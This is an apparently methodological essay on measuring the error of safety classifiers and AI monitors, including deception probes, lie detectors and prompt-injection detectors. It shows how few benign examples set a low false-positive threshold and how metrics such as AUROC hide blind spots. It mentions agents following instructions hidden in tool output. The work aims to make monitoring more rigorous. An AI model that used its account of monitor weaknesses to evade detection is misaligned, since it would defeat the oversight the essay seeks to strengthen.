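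Deception probes often reach this range. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes to tell whether a language model had been instructed to answer honestly or to lie. For the largest model, the probe's AUROC on one subset of 247 test examples was 1.000, with a bootstrap interval of 1.000 to 1.000. If the separation was perfect and the subset was about half honest and half deceptive, the method of separate pairs gives a lower limit of 0.976.

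Kumar's results also show how hard it is to rank classifiers whose AUROCs are close to 1. On the full test set of 200 honest and 200 deceptive examples, the best probes for four sizes of model had AUROCs of 0.999, 0.998, 0.999 and 1.000, with overlapping intervals. An AUROC of 0.998 means about 80 of the 40,000 honest-deceptive pairs were in the wrong order, and 0.999 means about 40. A single honest answer that outscored 40 deceptive ones would account for that difference.

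Small differences in AUROC can matter a great deal to a monitor. Under the equal-variance model, raising the AUROC from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the TPR at 1% FPR from 83% to 98%, so the monitor misses 2% of harmful examples instead of 17%. With 100 positives and 200 negatives, Hanley and McNeil's standard error at an AUROC of 0.99 is 0.007, nearly as large as the 0.009 difference between the two AUROCs.

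Testing classifiers on the same examples makes a difference in AUROC easier to detect, as it does for the TPR. *pROC* (2011), which introduced the R package, notes that a small difference between two AUROCs can be statistically significant if the ROC curves are strongly correlated. The package tests the difference with DeLong's method or a bootstrap that resamples whole examples.

### AUROC from cross-validation

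These standard errors apply to a classifier that was finished before testing. A researcher with only a few hundred labelled examples may also need them for training, and will then often use cross-validation. The researcher divides the examples into groups, called folds, trains a classifier on all but one fold, and uses it to score the fold left out. This is repeated until every example has a score.

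The resulting AUROC has further sources of error because the classifier depends on the sample. *pROC* cites Hanczar and colleagues (2010) on how a fairly large difference between AUROCs can be non-significant in a small sample. In simulations, they compared AUROCs estimated by cross-validation and other methods with the true AUROCs of the same classifiers. With small samples, the estimates typically differed considerably from the true values. Even with large samples, the two were only weakly correlated. Classifiers trained on large samples from one source differ little in their true AUROC, which makes the weak correlation less of a concern, but it does mean that a training run with an unusually high estimated AUROC is seldom much better than the others.

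Cross-validation can also bias the AUROC if the researcher pools the scores from all the folds to calculate a single value. Each fold's scores come from a different classifier, and a score of 0.6 may not mean the same thing in all of them.

In an extreme case, a dataset has ten positives and ten negatives whose features contain no useful information, and each example is scored by a classifier trained on the other 19. The classifier gives the left-out example a score equal to the share of positives in its training data, which is 9/19 (0.47) if the example is positive and 10/19 (0.53) if it is negative. Every negative therefore outscores every positive, and the pooled AUROC is 0, although the true value is 0.5.

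Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007) analysed this effect in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*. When a test fold has more than its share of positives, fewer are left for training, which tends to lower the scores of the examples in that fold. In simulations with random data and ten folds, they saw pooled AUROCs below 0.3. The bias shrinks as the classifier's real signal grows, so it should be small for a probe with an AUROC of 0.95. It matters more when testing whether a weak probe works at all.

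Pooling scores from different folds can lower the AUROC even when there is a signal. When Kolev and colleagues tested their sepsis method on 242 patients with sepsis and 75 other intensive-care patients, the average AUROC over five folds was 0.730, but pooling the raw scores gave 0.632. Some of the five classifiers gave generally higher scores than others, so pooling put some patients from different folds in the wrong order.

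Parker and colleagues recommend calculating an AUROC within each fold and averaging the results. Kolev and colleagues also converted each fold's scores to percentile ranks before pooling them, which again gave 0.730. Averaging over folds is much less useful for the TPR at 1% FPR. With five folds, each fold in the running example would have only 40 negatives, so a 1% limit would allow no false alarms.

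Leave-pair-out cross-validation avoids pooling. The researcher holds out one positive and one negative, trains a classifier on everything else, and checks whether the positive gets the higher score. The researcher repeats this for every pair, and the AUROC is the share of pairs in the right order. The two scores in each comparison come from the same classifier, and the mix of positives and negatives in the training data stays the same.

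*A comparison of AUC estimators in small-sample studies* (2009) recommends this method after finding that many standard forms of cross-validation gave AUROCs with large bias or variance. The method requires one training run per pair, or 20,000 for the running example. That is far too many for a large model but may be manageable for a small linear probe, and the paper mentions a shortcut for one type of linear classifier.

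Researchers sometimes use the spread of AUROCs across cross-validation folds as an error bar. According to *Validating the validation*, which reanalyses a comparison of models for predicting the biological activity of chemicals, earlier simulations by Varoquaux showed that the standard error across folds considerably understates the real error. The folds are not independent experiments, because their training sets overlap. With five folds, any two classifiers share three-quarters of their training data.

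### Equal AUROCs with different detection rates

A precise AUROC may still give little information about how a classifier performs at a low FPR. The following example uses two classifiers, each tested on 100 positives and 200 negatives.

One of the classifiers fails to detect a particular style of attack. It scores 90 of the 100 positives above all 200 negatives, but scores each of the other ten below 100 of the negatives. That puts 10 × 100 = 1,000 of the 20,000 pairs in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 0.95.

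The other classifier gives every attack a high score but scores one kind of harmless prompt, perhaps security homework, even higher. Ten negatives score above all 100 positives, and the remaining 190 score below every positive. Again, 1,000 pairs are in the wrong order and the AUROC is 0.95.

| Classifier | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses one style of attack | 0.95 | 90% | 90% |
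| Overreacts to one kind of harmless prompt | 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| Running example, true values | 0.95 | 50% | 75% |

DeLong's standard error is 0.015 for both classifiers, so they would look identical even with error bars. A developer who can tolerate an FPR of only 1% should choose the classifier that misses some attacks, because the other is useless at that limit. The second classifier is better if the developer can tolerate an FPR of 5%.

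The AUROC does not distinguish them because it weights every part of the FPR range equally. The area under the ROC curve between 0% and 1% FPR is at most 0.01, so a classifier that detects nothing in that range has an AUROC at most 0.01 lower than if it detected everything there. This difference is less than one standard error in the running example. *pROC* therefore warns against using the total area when only high specificity matters, and the package offers the partial AUC, which is the area over a limited range.

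Real monitors show similar gaps. The false-claims probe in *AgentDecept* had an AUROC of 0.979 but a TPR of 19% at 1% FPR. Gao's audit of activation monitors, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a more extreme case in the AgentDojo setting, where an agent may follow instructions hidden in a tool's output. A secondary monitor that averaged the model's activations had an AUROC of 0.9215, but it detected none of the 38 positive cases at the threshold Gao had set for a 5% FPR limit, and only four at the threshold for 10%.

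The AUROC gives little weight to the strict end of the curve, but this may explain only part of the gap because the two figures have different units. The AUROC compares individual runs of the agent, while the detection rate counts security cases. Gao ran each case up to ten times, and a case could trigger a false alarm if any one of its safe runs scored above the threshold. Gao also set both thresholds by the strict rank rule, and they turned out stricter than intended, since the monitor raised no false alarms in the test at either one.

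A cleaner comparison in the same audit keeps the unit fixed. For the monitor that predicts whether a Llama model will refuse a request, Gao tried a training objective that rewarded good ranking only at FPRs up to 10%. The AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but the TPR at the 10% threshold rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms than before. Choosing the monitor with the higher AUROC would therefore have meant choosing the one that performed worse at that threshold. Gao calls the result exploratory because the test results were already known when the experiment was designed. A version aimed at the 5% limit reduced the TPR from 72% to 57%.

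### When AUROC is the better choice

Some studies of probes have purposes other than raising alarms. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, July 2026) examines how well a model's internal representations separate lies from truthful answers, and how this depends on the type of lie and the layer of the model. It builds on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies told by open-weight models, and uses AUROC as its main measure because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. Kottas and colleagues make a similar case for AUROC in early medical studies, before anyone has settled on a cut-off for the test.

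Some of Moustafa and colleagues' results would be hard to interpret without AUROC. They trained probes on one set of lies and tested them on others, including cases where the model falsely denies knowing something hazardous. On those lies, a standard linear probe had an AUROC of about 0.14, so honest answers usually scored higher than lies, and reversing the scores would have given a strong AUROC of 0.86. The probe caught at most 1% of the lies at its default threshold, which on its own would suggest that it had found no signal. The TPR at 1% FPR could not have shown the reversal either, since it would be close to zero both for a probe that ranks examples backwards and for one that guesses.

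A high detection rate at a default threshold can also mislead. On a task where the model tries to convince the user of something false about itself, another probe caught practically 100% of the lies, but its AUROC was only 0.54. If all the lies score above the threshold, every honest answer below it scores lower than every lie. The share of honest answers below the threshold therefore can't exceed the AUROC, so the probe must have flagged at least 46% of honest answers.

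AUROC suits this kind of research, but it should still be reported with error bars. Moustafa and colleagues chose not to test their comparisons exhaustively for statistical significance, and some of the differences they discuss are as small as 0.41 against 0.40. With a few hundred examples, the standard error near chance is about 0.035, which is far too large to resolve such a difference. They also acknowledge that a deployed lie detector would need a strict limit on false positives, but they leave testing their probes under such a limit to future work.

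## Other metrics compared on the same small sample

AUROC gives little weight to strict false-positive limits, and the TPR at 1% FPR depends on two or three benign examples. Papers often recommend one of several other metrics as more stable.

### What makes a metric stable

A fairer way to compare metrics is to divide the difference between two classifiers' scores by the standard error, because a small standard error alone doesn't make a metric useful. A metric that always came out at 0.9 would have a standard error of zero, but it couldn't be used to distinguish a good classifier from a bad one. In the running example, the standard error of the AUROC is about a tenth of that of the TPR at 1% FPR, but the AUROC also changes much less when a classifier improves.

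Suppose a better classifier has a true AUROC of 0.97, with scores that are again normal with equal spread. Its true TPR at 1% FPR is 63%, compared with 50% for the original. That difference of 13 percentage points is 1.1 times the standard error of 11.7 points. The AUROC difference is 0.02, which is 1.7 times its standard error of 0.012. In this comparison, AUROC is only about one and a half times as sensitive as TPR at 1% FPR, even though its standard error is about a tenth as large.

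The same test works for the other candidates:

- Partial AUC, the area over a limited range of FPR, gives the average TPR over that range when divided by its width.
- Average precision is based on precision, the share of flagged examples that are positive. It sets the threshold at each positive's score in turn and averages the precision. Many papers call it the area under the precision–recall curve, or AUPRC.
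- Balanced accuracy is the average of the TPR and 1 minus the FPR.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the TPR.
- Log loss and the Brier score apply to classifiers that output probabilities. If p is the probability given to the correct label, log loss averages −ln(p) and the Brier score averages (1 − p)². Lower values are better for both.
- A fitted ROC curve comes from distributions that the evaluator fits to the scores.

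| Metric | True AUROC 0.95 | True AUROC 0.97 | Standard error | Difference ÷ standard error | Test negatives that matter most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.950 | 0.970 | 0.012 | 1.7 | All 200 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 50% | 63% | 11.7 points | 1.1 | Top 3 |
| TPR at 5% FPR | 75% | 84% | 6.4 points | 1.4 | Top 11 |
| TPR at 10% FPR | 85% | 92% | 4.5 points | 1.4 | Top 21 |
| Partial AUC, 0 to 1%, as average TPR | 38% | 50% | 12.2 points | 1.0 | Top 2 |
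| Partial AUC, 0 to 10%, as average TPR | 71% | 80% | 5.8 points | 1.7 | Top 20 |
| Average precision | 0.914 | 0.947 | 0.021 | 1.6 | Top 20 or so |
| TPR at a fixed threshold | 50% | 63% | 5.0 points | 2.6 | None |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.878 | 0.908 | 0.020 | 1.5 | All 200 |
| F1 | 0.827 | 0.868 | 0.026 | 1.6 | All 200 |
| Log loss | 0.266 | 0.207 | 0.031 | 1.9 | All 200, mainly the highest |
| Brier score | 0.081 | 0.062 | 0.010 | 1.9 | All 200, mainly the highest |
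| TPR at 1% FPR from a fitted normal curve | 50% | 63% | 6.7 points | 1.9 | All 200 |

The standard errors are large-sample values for the weaker classifier. The fixed threshold has a true FPR of exactly 1% for both classifiers. Balanced accuracy and F1 use a fixed threshold halfway between the two mean scores. Log loss and the Brier score assume that the probabilities are correct for a test set in which a third of the examples are positive.

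If the evaluator tests each classifier on a separate sample, the ratio has to reach about 2.8 before a 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. No metric in the table reaches that. Using the same examples for both classifiers helps, but small differences still take many examples to detect. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* (Emir, Can and colleagues, 2026) considers two tests given to the same people, with AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.82. An 80% chance of detecting the difference required between 909 and 3,709 people in each group, depending on the type of data and the correlation between the tests.

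### Looser false-positive limits

Ten of the 200 negatives score above the threshold at 5% FPR, and 20 do at 10% FPR. The ratio is 1.4 at both limits, compared with 1.1 at 1% FPR. It doesn't rise between 5% and 10% because the two classifiers' ROC curves move closer together as their true-positive rates approach 1.

A looser FPR limit, such as 10%, also makes results easier to compare across papers, because almost any test set is large enough to support it. Jiménez-López, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2025) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks Fueled by Few-Short Learning to Detect Privacy Leakage* that the choice of a low FPR depends on the size of the evaluation set, which makes results from different set-ups hard to compare.

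But the TPR at 5% or 10% FPR doesn't show the TPR at 1%. The classifier that scores one kind of harmless prompt too high catches every positive at 5% FPR and none at 1%. A 5% FPR would also produce about 50,000 false alarms on the million messages considered earlier. The looser limits are most useful when a flag only triggers a second, more careful check.

### Partial AUC

With 200 negatives, the partial AUC from 0 to 10% false-positive rate is the average of 20 TPRs, each measured with the threshold set at one of the 20 highest negative scores. Its ratio is 1.7, the same as for the full AUROC.

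Averaging over a range of false-positive rates improves on the TPR at 1% FPR only if the range is wide. Taub, Grabovski and colleagues (2026), in *LeakBoost*, a paper on privacy attacks, argue that partial AUC is a more stable measure, but they don't test this. They use a range of 0 to 1%, which covers 100 false positives in their test set of 10,000 negatives but only two in the running example.

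In the draw used earlier, the two highest-scoring negatives score 2.84 and 2.61, with 30 and 39 of the 100 positives above them. The partial AUC, expressed as the average TPR from 0 to 1% FPR, is therefore 34.5%. Replacing the top negative with an ordinary one leaves 2.61 and 2.27 as the highest negative scores and raises the average by 11 points, to 45.5%. The same change raises the TPR at 1% FPR by 8 points, so the partial AUC is less stable here.

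Average TPR over FPRs from 0 to 10% is steadier but mostly reflects performance above 1% FPR. If the running example's classifier caught nothing below 1% FPR, its average TPR over this range would fall by less than 4 points, from 71% to 67%.

Statisticians disagree about whether partial AUC detects differences better than the full area. In simulations from *Simultaneous inference for partial areas under receiver operating curves* (Wechsung and Konietschke, 2021), with 100 examples in each group, the paper's test found a difference of 0.061 in 88% of runs using the partial area and 55% using the full one. This comparison is generous to the partial area, which covered FPRs up to 80% and TPRs above 60% and so could be at most 0.32. A difference of 0.061 is a much bigger change in that area than in the full AUROC.

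Wechsung and Konietschke also warn that very narrow ranges drastically reduce the effective sample size. Their test was designed to find a difference 5% of the time when none existed. With 30 examples per group and an FPR range of 0 to 20%, it did so only 0.9% of the time, which means it would also miss more real differences than intended.

Parodi, Verda and colleagues (2022), in *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve*, recommend the full AUROC over the partial AUC when both ROC curves have the regular shape that equal-variance normal scores produce. For such curves, both metrics rank the classifiers the same way, and the full AUROC uses more of the data. When they compared two genes as markers of ovarian cancer in 53 tissue samples, the p-value was 0.027 with the full AUROC and 0.141 with the partial AUC. For two markers of mesothelioma, one of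 which had a clearly asymmetrical curve, the p-value was 0.043 with the full AUROC and below 0.001 with the partial AUC.

The choice therefore depends on the shape of the curves, which an evaluator with 200 negatives can't estimate well at low FPRs. Choosing the range after looking at the curves would also make a difference due to chance look more convincing than it is.

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao used partial AUC as a training objective rather than as a metric. Training for FPRs up to 10% lowered the AUROC but improved detection at the 10% limit, while training for the 5% limit made detection worse. The published rates correspond to 491 positives, so the 10% version caught 16 more and the 5% version caught 71 fewer. Ignoring error in the thresholds, these changes are about 1.7 and 7 standard errors, so the evidence for the loss is much stronger than the evidence for the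 gain.

### Average precision

Average precision uses every negative but is most sensitive to the ones with the highest scores. McDermott, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, express both metrics in terms of the FPR:

AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − P(negative) × E[FPR(t) / P(score > t)]

Here t is the score of a randomly chosen positive, E is the average over such positives, and P(score > t) is the share of all examples that score above t. AUPRC divides the FPR by this share, so false alarms count for more at strict thresholds. In the running example, the classifier flags 17% of all examples at an FPR of 1% and 35% at an FPR of 10%, so each percentage point of FPR counts about twice as much at the stricter threshold.

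McDermott and colleagues also consider fixing a single mistake by swapping a negative with the positive just below it. Every such swap raises AUROC by the same amount, 1/20,000 in the running example, but raises average precision more near the top of the ranking. In the draw used earlier, swapping the negative at 2.84 with the positive at 2.82 adds 0.00031 to average precision, while swapping the negative at 2.27 with the positive at 2.25 adds 0.00017. Replacing the top negative with an ordinary one raises average precision by about 0.010 and AUROC by about 0.003.

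This sensitivity is useful for a monitor that must raise few false alarms, but average precision also depends on prevalence, the share of examples that are positive. The running example's classifier has a true average precision of 0.91 when one example in three is positive, 0.40 when one in 100 is, and 0.03 when one in 10,000 is. Average precision measured on a test set with many positives is therefore almost useless for estimating precision in real traffic.

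Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, show that changing the prevalence can even reverse the order of two classifiers. They advise against resampling the test set to match real traffic. The evaluator should instead measure the TPR and FPR as precisely as possible and calculate the precision at any prevalence π:

Precision = TPR × π / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

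With 200 negatives, the FPR is too uncertain to estimate precision well at a low prevalence. Suppose a threshold fixed in advance has a TPR of 50% and gives two false alarms. The 95% interval for its FPR runs from 0.12% to 3.6%, so if one message in 10,000 is harmful, its precision could be anywhere from 0.14% to 4%.

Many researchers prefer average precision to AUROC because they consider AUROC misleading when positives are rare. *VAE-Inf* (2026), which proposes a classifier for such data, says that even a large improvement in finding positives may barely change the AUROC. That is true, but a small change is a problem only if it is small compared with the standard error. In the running example, average precision separates the two classifiers no better than AUROC does.

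McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 128 that called AUPRC the better metric for imbalanced data. Of these, 31 gave no citation, and another 39 cited only works that don't make the claim. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) also finds no grounds for calling AUROC misleading. It explains that AUPRC tends to be lower on imbalanced data because it measures something different, not because AUROC overstates performance.

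The harm done by false alarms is a sound argument for using precision. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUROC for its own purpose because even a small FPR can produce many false positives among the detections when negatives greatly outnumber positives. McDermott and colleagues accept AUPRC when false positives are a serious problem and only the highest-scoring examples matter. They prefer AUROC when missed positives are the more serious problem, or when nobody yet knows how the classifier will be used.

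They also found that AUPRC can favour groups in which positives are common. In simulations, they repeatedly improved a classifier's scores for two groups, one with 5% positives and one with 1%. Choosing improvements by AUPRC mainly helped the 5% group, and in one version it reduced the 1% group's AUROC. A developer who selects monitors by AUPRC could neglect users or topics where attacks are rare.

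### Metrics at a fixed threshold

If the evaluator fixes the threshold beforehand, the test negatives no longer affect the TPR. The TPR's standard error falls from 11.7 points to 5.0, and the ratio of 2.6 is the highest in the table. These figures assume that both thresholds have a true FPR of exactly 1%. A developer who chose the thresholds from another 200 negatives would have the same threshold error as before and could mistake a looser threshold for a better classifier.

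The evaluator therefore has to report the FPR as well. In Gao's results for the Models Under Pressure data, where monitors look for high-stakes requests, a monitor that used only the text caught 66.6% of positives and one that used the model's activations caught 64.6%, both at thresholds set for a 10% FPR limit. The text monitor caught slightly more positives but also had a higher FPR on the test data, 5.0% compared with 2.0%.

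Balanced accuracy and F1 each combine the two kinds of error into one number. The next table shows both metrics for the running example's classifier at two thresholds.

| Threshold | TPR | FPR | Balanced accuracy | F1, 1 in 3 positive | F1, 1 in 100 positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 50% | 1% | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| 1.28 | 85% | 10% | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.14 |

Balanced accuracy is higher at the lower threshold because it weights a percentage point of FPR the same as a percentage point of TPR. On the million messages, lowering the threshold from 2.33 to 1.28 would catch 35 more harmful messages and add about 90,000 false alarms.

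The lower threshold has the higher F1 on the test set, but the higher threshold does when one example in 100 is positive. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) notes that F1 ignores true negatives, the benign examples that the classifier correctly leaves unflagged. The usual ways of choosing a threshold for F1 can also give a false-positive rate far from a strict limit. For example, *VAE-Inf* flags as many examples as there are positives. In the running example, that rule would flag 100 of the 300 examples, including 17 negatives, for an FPR of 8.5%.

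### Log loss and the Brier score

Log loss and the Brier score both have a ratio of 1.9, but this assumes that the classifiers output correct probabilities. Many safety classifiers output scores that can't be read as probabilities, and an evaluator would first need more labelled data to convert them.

When a system uses the probabilities, these metrics can reveal errors that ranking metrics miss. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* gives the example of dividing every probability from a cancer model by 100. Doctors would then advise against advanced surgery even for patients at extremely high risk, but the AUROC, AUPRC and partial AUC would not change.

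A single confident mistake can dominate the log loss on a small test set. Karne and Balaji's guard model gave some harmless robot instructions scores within about 10⁻⁸ of 1. If the score were a probability, one such negative would add 18.4 to the total log loss. Over 300 examples, that raises the average by 0.061, which is more than the 0.059 difference between the two classifiers in the running example. The Brier score is less sensitive to such a mistake, since one example can add at most 1/300, or 0.003.

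Neither metric measures how many positives the classifier would catch at a 1% FPR. Both also depend on prevalence, because probabilities that are correct when a third of examples are positive will be far too high when almost all traffic is benign.

### Fitted ROC curves

An evaluator can use all 300 scores to estimate the TPR at 1% FPR by assuming a shape for the two distributions. The most common choice is the binormal model, in which both groups have normal scores, possibly with different spreads. Dowd and colleagues give its ROC curve as

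TPR = Φ(β₀ + β₁ × Φ⁻¹(FPR))

Here β₀ is the difference between the mean scores divided by the standard deviation of the positives, and β₁ is the standard deviation of the negatives divided by that of the positives. Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. In the running example, β₀ is 2.33 and β₁ is 1. At an FPR of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the TPR is Φ(0), or 50%.

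The ordinary negatives determine the mean and standard deviation of the normal curve, which are used to calculate where the top 1% should begin. This reduces the standard error from 11.7 points to 6.7, but the estimate's accuracy depends on the tail following the same normal curve as the rest of the scores.

Suppose instead that 1.5% of benign prompts are odd, perhaps security homework, and their scores are normally distributed with mean 4 and standard deviation 0.5. The other benign prompts and the positives score as before. A sample of 200 negatives contains three odd prompts on average.

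| Metric | True value, no odd prompts | True value, 1.5% odd prompts | Fall in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR at 1% FPR | 50% | 7% | 3.7 |
| Average precision | 0.91 | 0.84 | 3.6 |
| Partial AUC, 0 to 10%, as average TPR | 71% | 59% | 2.0 |
| AUROC | 0.950 | 0.937 | 1.1 |
| TPR at 5% FPR | 75% | 70% | 0.8 |
| TPR at 10% FPR | 85% | 83% | 0.4 |

The classifier has become nearly useless at a 1% FPR limit, but its AUROC and its TPRs at looser limits hardly change. Average precision falls almost as sharply as the TPR at 1% FPR.

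A normal curve fitted to these negatives has a mean of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 1.11, which puts the 1% threshold at 2.64. The fitted TPR at 1% FPR is therefore 38%, but the true value is 7%. The true FPR at this threshold is 1.9%. More data would reduce the variance of the TPR estimate but would not correct its error.

The unfitted estimate can fail on the same population. About 42% of samples contain two or fewer odd prompts. In those samples, the third-highest negative score almost always belongs to an ordinary prompt, and the reported TPR is typically between a third and a half. In the other 58%, which contain three or more, the unfitted estimate usually falls sharply, while the averaging in the fitted curve hides most of that drop.

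Excluding outliers would make the estimates worse, because for a safety classifier the outliers may be real prompts that will cause most of the false alarms. *A robust approach for ROC curves with covariates* (2020) develops methods that limit the influence of unusual observations, and its example has six outliers among the healthy subjects. Limiting the influence of outliers makes sense if they are measurement errors.

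More flexible curves solve only part of the problem. *A smooth ROC curve estimator based on log-concave density estimates* calls its method somewhat robust, based on simulations with slightly heavy tails, but advises against using it when a group's scores have two peaks, which the odd prompts would cause. *Semiparametric Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis* found that a model that used the wrong scale for the scores tended to underestimate the ROC curve at low FPRs, even with 300 examples in each group.

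Two reasonable models can also agree where there are enough data to check them but disagree in the tail. Parodi and colleagues describe a curve in which the odds of flagging a positive are a constant multiple of the odds of flagging a negative. A multiple of 66 gives an AUROC of 0.95, as in the running example.

| FPR | TPR, normal model | TPR, constant odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
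| 5% | 75% | 78% |
| 1% | 50% | 40% |
| 0.1% | 22% | 6% |

With 100 positives and 200 negatives, the differences between the models at 5% and 10% FPR are smaller than one standard error, so we could not tell from the data which model was right. But the choice of model would change the estimated TPR at 0.1% FPR by more than a factor of three.

Gao's audit mentions recent work that models the shape of monitors' ROC curves at low FPRs, but avoids extrapolating into the tail. An evaluator who fits such a curve can plot it against the sample ROC curve and report both estimates, along with the number of negatives beyond the threshold.

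## Repeated, mislabelled and unrepresentative benign examples

Every error estimate so far assumes that the negatives are independent, that they are benign, and that they come from the same source as the traffic the classifier will be used on. Small test sets can violate all three assumptions. The TPR at 1% FPR is affected most, because so few negatives determine its threshold.

### Rows that share a template

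Evaluators often write a few templates and make many rows from each. Every benign row released in *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test set for prompt-injection detectors, is a language model's paraphrase of a benign prompt from an existing collection. Rows from the same template or original prompt tend to get similar scores, so 200 rows from 20 templates carry less information than 200 separate prompts.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

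Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of rows per template. The correlation ρ is 0 if rows from the same template are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they all behave identically. Dividing the number of rows by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ten rows per template and a ρ of 0.1 give a design effect of 1.9, so 200 rows are equivalent to about 105 independent ones. If the negatives in the running example were correlated to this degree, the standard error of the TPR at 1% FPR would rise from 11.7 points to about 15.

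Adding rows from the same templates helps less and less. With 1,000 rows from the 20 templates, the design effect would be 5.9 and the effective sample size 169, still smaller than that of 200 separate prompts.

Uneven template sizes reduce the effective sample size further when ρ is positive. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* suggests setting m to the average number of rows per template when the sizes differ. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, shows that this understates the error if ρ is positive, because large templates contribute more pairs of related rows. A better value for m is the sum of the squared template sizes divided by the total number of rows. Suppose one template supplies 105 of the 200 rows and the other 19 supply five each. The average is ten and the better value is 57.5. With a ρ of 0.1, the effective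 sample size is 105 if m is the average and 30 if m is the better value.

For a threshold, the relevant ρ is the correlation between rows in whether they score above it, which can differ from the correlation between their scores. Noonan scored 11,873 reading-comprehension questions with a question-answering model. For questions about the same paragraph, the correlation between scores was almost exactly zero, but the correlation in whether a question scored in the top 10% was 0.064. The correlation at a threshold can also be lower than the correlation between scores. Noonan calculated that 200 normally distributed scores in groups of four, with a correlation of 0.6 between scores in the same group, have an effective sample size of 102 at a 10% limit and 130 at a 1% limit.

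An evaluator with 200 negatives can't estimate this ρ at a 1% limit. Noonan's method calculates the design effect from the variance in the number of rows per template that score above the threshold. With 20 templates of equal size and two false alarms, the estimate is 0.96 if they come from different templates and 2.0 if they come from the same one.

In the worst case, all ten rows from a template get the same score. The third-highest negative score then belongs to the highest-scoring template, so the sample is equivalent to 20 examples with the threshold set at the highest score. The true FPR averages 1 in 21, or 4.8%, and falls between 0.1% and 17% in 95% of samples.

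Some test sets contain exact copies of benign examples. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested detectors that screen the output of an AI agent's tools for planted instructions. Liu replayed the same 339 tool calls from the AgentDojo benchmark under three attacks and labelled an output benign if the attack had not changed it. This produced 585 benign rows, but the attacks went into the same places each time, so the rows must be 195 outputs repeated three times. A 1% limit on the false-positive rate would allow five false alarms among 585 distinct outputs, but here it allows only one output to be flagged, because all three copies of an output get the same score.

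### Resampling by template

The bootstrap can account for shared templates if the evaluator resamples whole templates instead of rows. In the running example, each resample would draw 20 templates with replacement, keep all ten rows of each, and choose the threshold again. If a template also supplies positives, its positives and negatives should stay together in each resample.

Suppose the three highest-scoring negatives all come from one template. All three are missing from about 5% of resamples if the evaluator resamples rows, but from 36% if the evaluator resamples templates. When they are missing, the threshold in the draw used earlier falls to 2.09 or lower. Resampling templates gives a wider interval because it accounts for the possibility that another evaluator might not have written that template.

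Anthropic found that standard errors that account for related questions can be more than three times as large as naive ones on popular language-model benchmarks. But 20 templates may be too few for this correction to be reliable. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a standard minimum of about 50 clusters, because the corrected errors tend to be too small with fewer.

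A guarantee on the true FPR should also use the number of templates as its sample size. If the evaluator takes the highest score from each of the 20 templates, the rank rule can't guarantee an FPR limit below about 14% at 95% confidence. With 23 independent templates, the same rule gave no valid threshold for Gao's browser-agent monitor.

### False alarms per row and per task

Rows also belong together when they are steps of one task. An agent monitor may score every step, but a user whose task the monitor interrupts cares whether it raised any false alarm at all. If each of n benign steps has an independent probability p of causing one, the false-alarm rate per task is

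1 − (1 − p)^n

Gao's audit, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the results for a 5% rate per row. The last column shows the same calculation for a 1% rate.

| Steps in the task | Tasks with a false alarm, 5% per row | Tasks with a false alarm, 1% per row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 18.2% |

The steps in a task are rarely independent. With a false-positive rate of 5% per row, a ten-step task could have a rate anywhere from 5%, if the false alarms always occur together, to 50%, if they never do. The rate per task therefore can't be calculated from the rate per row, however many rows are tested.

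Liu measured the share of benign tool outputs each detector flagged and the share of benign tasks it would block. On AgentDojo, ProtectAI v1 flagged 3.5% of benign outputs and blocked 12.4% of tasks, with 12 false alarms in 12 different tasks. On a second benchmark, τ-bench, it flagged 5.1% of outputs but blocked only 6.8% of tasks, because about 78 false alarms fell in 46 tasks. The newer ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of AgentDojo's benign outputs and blocked 69.1% of tasks.

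An evaluator can avoid converting per-row rates to per-task rates by treating each task as one example and using its highest step score. If a task has ten independent steps, keeping the false-positive rate per task at 1% requires a rate per row of about 0.1%, which takes at least 2,995 independent negative rows to certify. Certifying 1% per task directly takes 299 negative tasks. With ten steps each, that is about the same number of rows, but the steps within a task don't have to be independent.

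The TPR must use the same unit as the FPR, because a harmful task with ten suspicious steps also gives the monitor ten chances to catch it. *AgentDecept* set its FPR per turn but counted detections per task.

### Harmful examples labelled benign

A harmful example mislabelled as benign distorts the results most when the classifier works well, because the classifier gives it a high score and the evaluator counts that as a false alarm.

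Suppose three of the running example's 200 "benign" rows are really harmful and score 3.50, 3.20 and 2.90, replacing three ordinary negatives that scored 0. All three score above 2.84, the highest score of a genuine negative in the earlier draw, so the 1% threshold rises from 2.27 to 2.90. If 28 of the 100 positives score above 2.90, the reported TPR falls from 52% to 28%. The two rows counted as false alarms at this threshold are correct detections, and the threshold's true FPR is about 0.2%.

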